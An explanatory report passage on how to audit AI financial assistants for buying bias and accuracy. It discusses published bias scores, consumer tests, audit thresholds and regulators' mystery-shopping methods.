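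An audit can test the wrong interface. Developers can query a model directly, which is cheaper than using the consumer app but may leave out the app's instructions, search tools and memory of the user. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) treated direct access and the app as separate systems when testing chatbots for harmful content. A financial auditor could run most questions through the developer interface and repeat a random sample in the app. If the answers differ, the app's answers matter more because they are the ones customers receive.

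*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) found that an instruction to take a particular investment stance had less effect as the text grew longer. An assistant that starts out balanced might therefore become less so during a long conversation. The tester should ask for some ratings at the start of a conversation and others after a long discussion. *ShiJianBench* (2026) goes further by simulating consultations in which the investor's beliefs change in response to the adviser's messages.

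### Published audits and the limits they use

The nearest thing to a public ranking of buying bias comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave models equal arguments for buying and selling. The conference version of their paper, from November 2025, keeps the sign of each score, so it shows whether a model preferred to buy or sell:

*bias score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)*

Across sectors, Llama 4 Scout scored from 0.74 to 0.93, DeepSeek-V3 from 0.64 to 0.92, and GPT-4.1 from −0.23 to 0.13. A score of 0.9 means about 95% buys, and −0.2 means 40%. Five of the six models favoured buying in every sector. Scores were also generally lower for smaller companies. LinqAlpha, a company where one of the researchers works, hosts a public leaderboard that covers more models. A ranking of models is only a rough guide to assistants, though, because a product's instructions and search tools can change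 its answers.

Consumer groups have tested finished products, but mainly for accuracy. The UK group Which? tested six AI tools in 2025, and Perplexity had the highest reliability score, 71%, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025). In *Can you trust AI*, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. In another Which? test, described in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, five chatbots answered 15 common questions. A test of that size can reveal serious mistakes, but it can't measure how strongly an assistant favours buying.

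None of these audits appears to set a level of optimism at which an assistant fails. Kong and colleagues use pass-or-fail requirements, such as including failed companies and accepting "do not know" as an answer, but only to judge whether a test is valid. CFA Institute advises firms to document their own acceptable thresholds but does not suggest a figure. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks.

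Who runs an audit affects what it can reveal. A firm knows its assistant's instructions and when the model changes, but it has a reason to publish only good results. An outsider is more independent but may not notice an update. A regulator could be independent and also have access to the firm's records, and some regulators already do similar work. Researchers at Spain's regulator, the CNMV, ran the Ibex 35 test, and the CNMV has warned of the risks of using chatbots to invest without human supervision, according to the OECD's *Spanish Regulator Warns of AI Investment Risks Without Human Oversight* (2026).

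France's markets regulator, the AMF, already uses a form of matched pair to test human advisers. Between September 2025 and February 2026, it sent mystery shoppers to banks posing as either risk-averse or risk-loving customers. The AMF's *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* reports that the advisers' questions were inadequate and had worsened since the previous two campaigns. An auditor could use the same two customer profiles to question an AI assistant about hundreds of stocks in a day.
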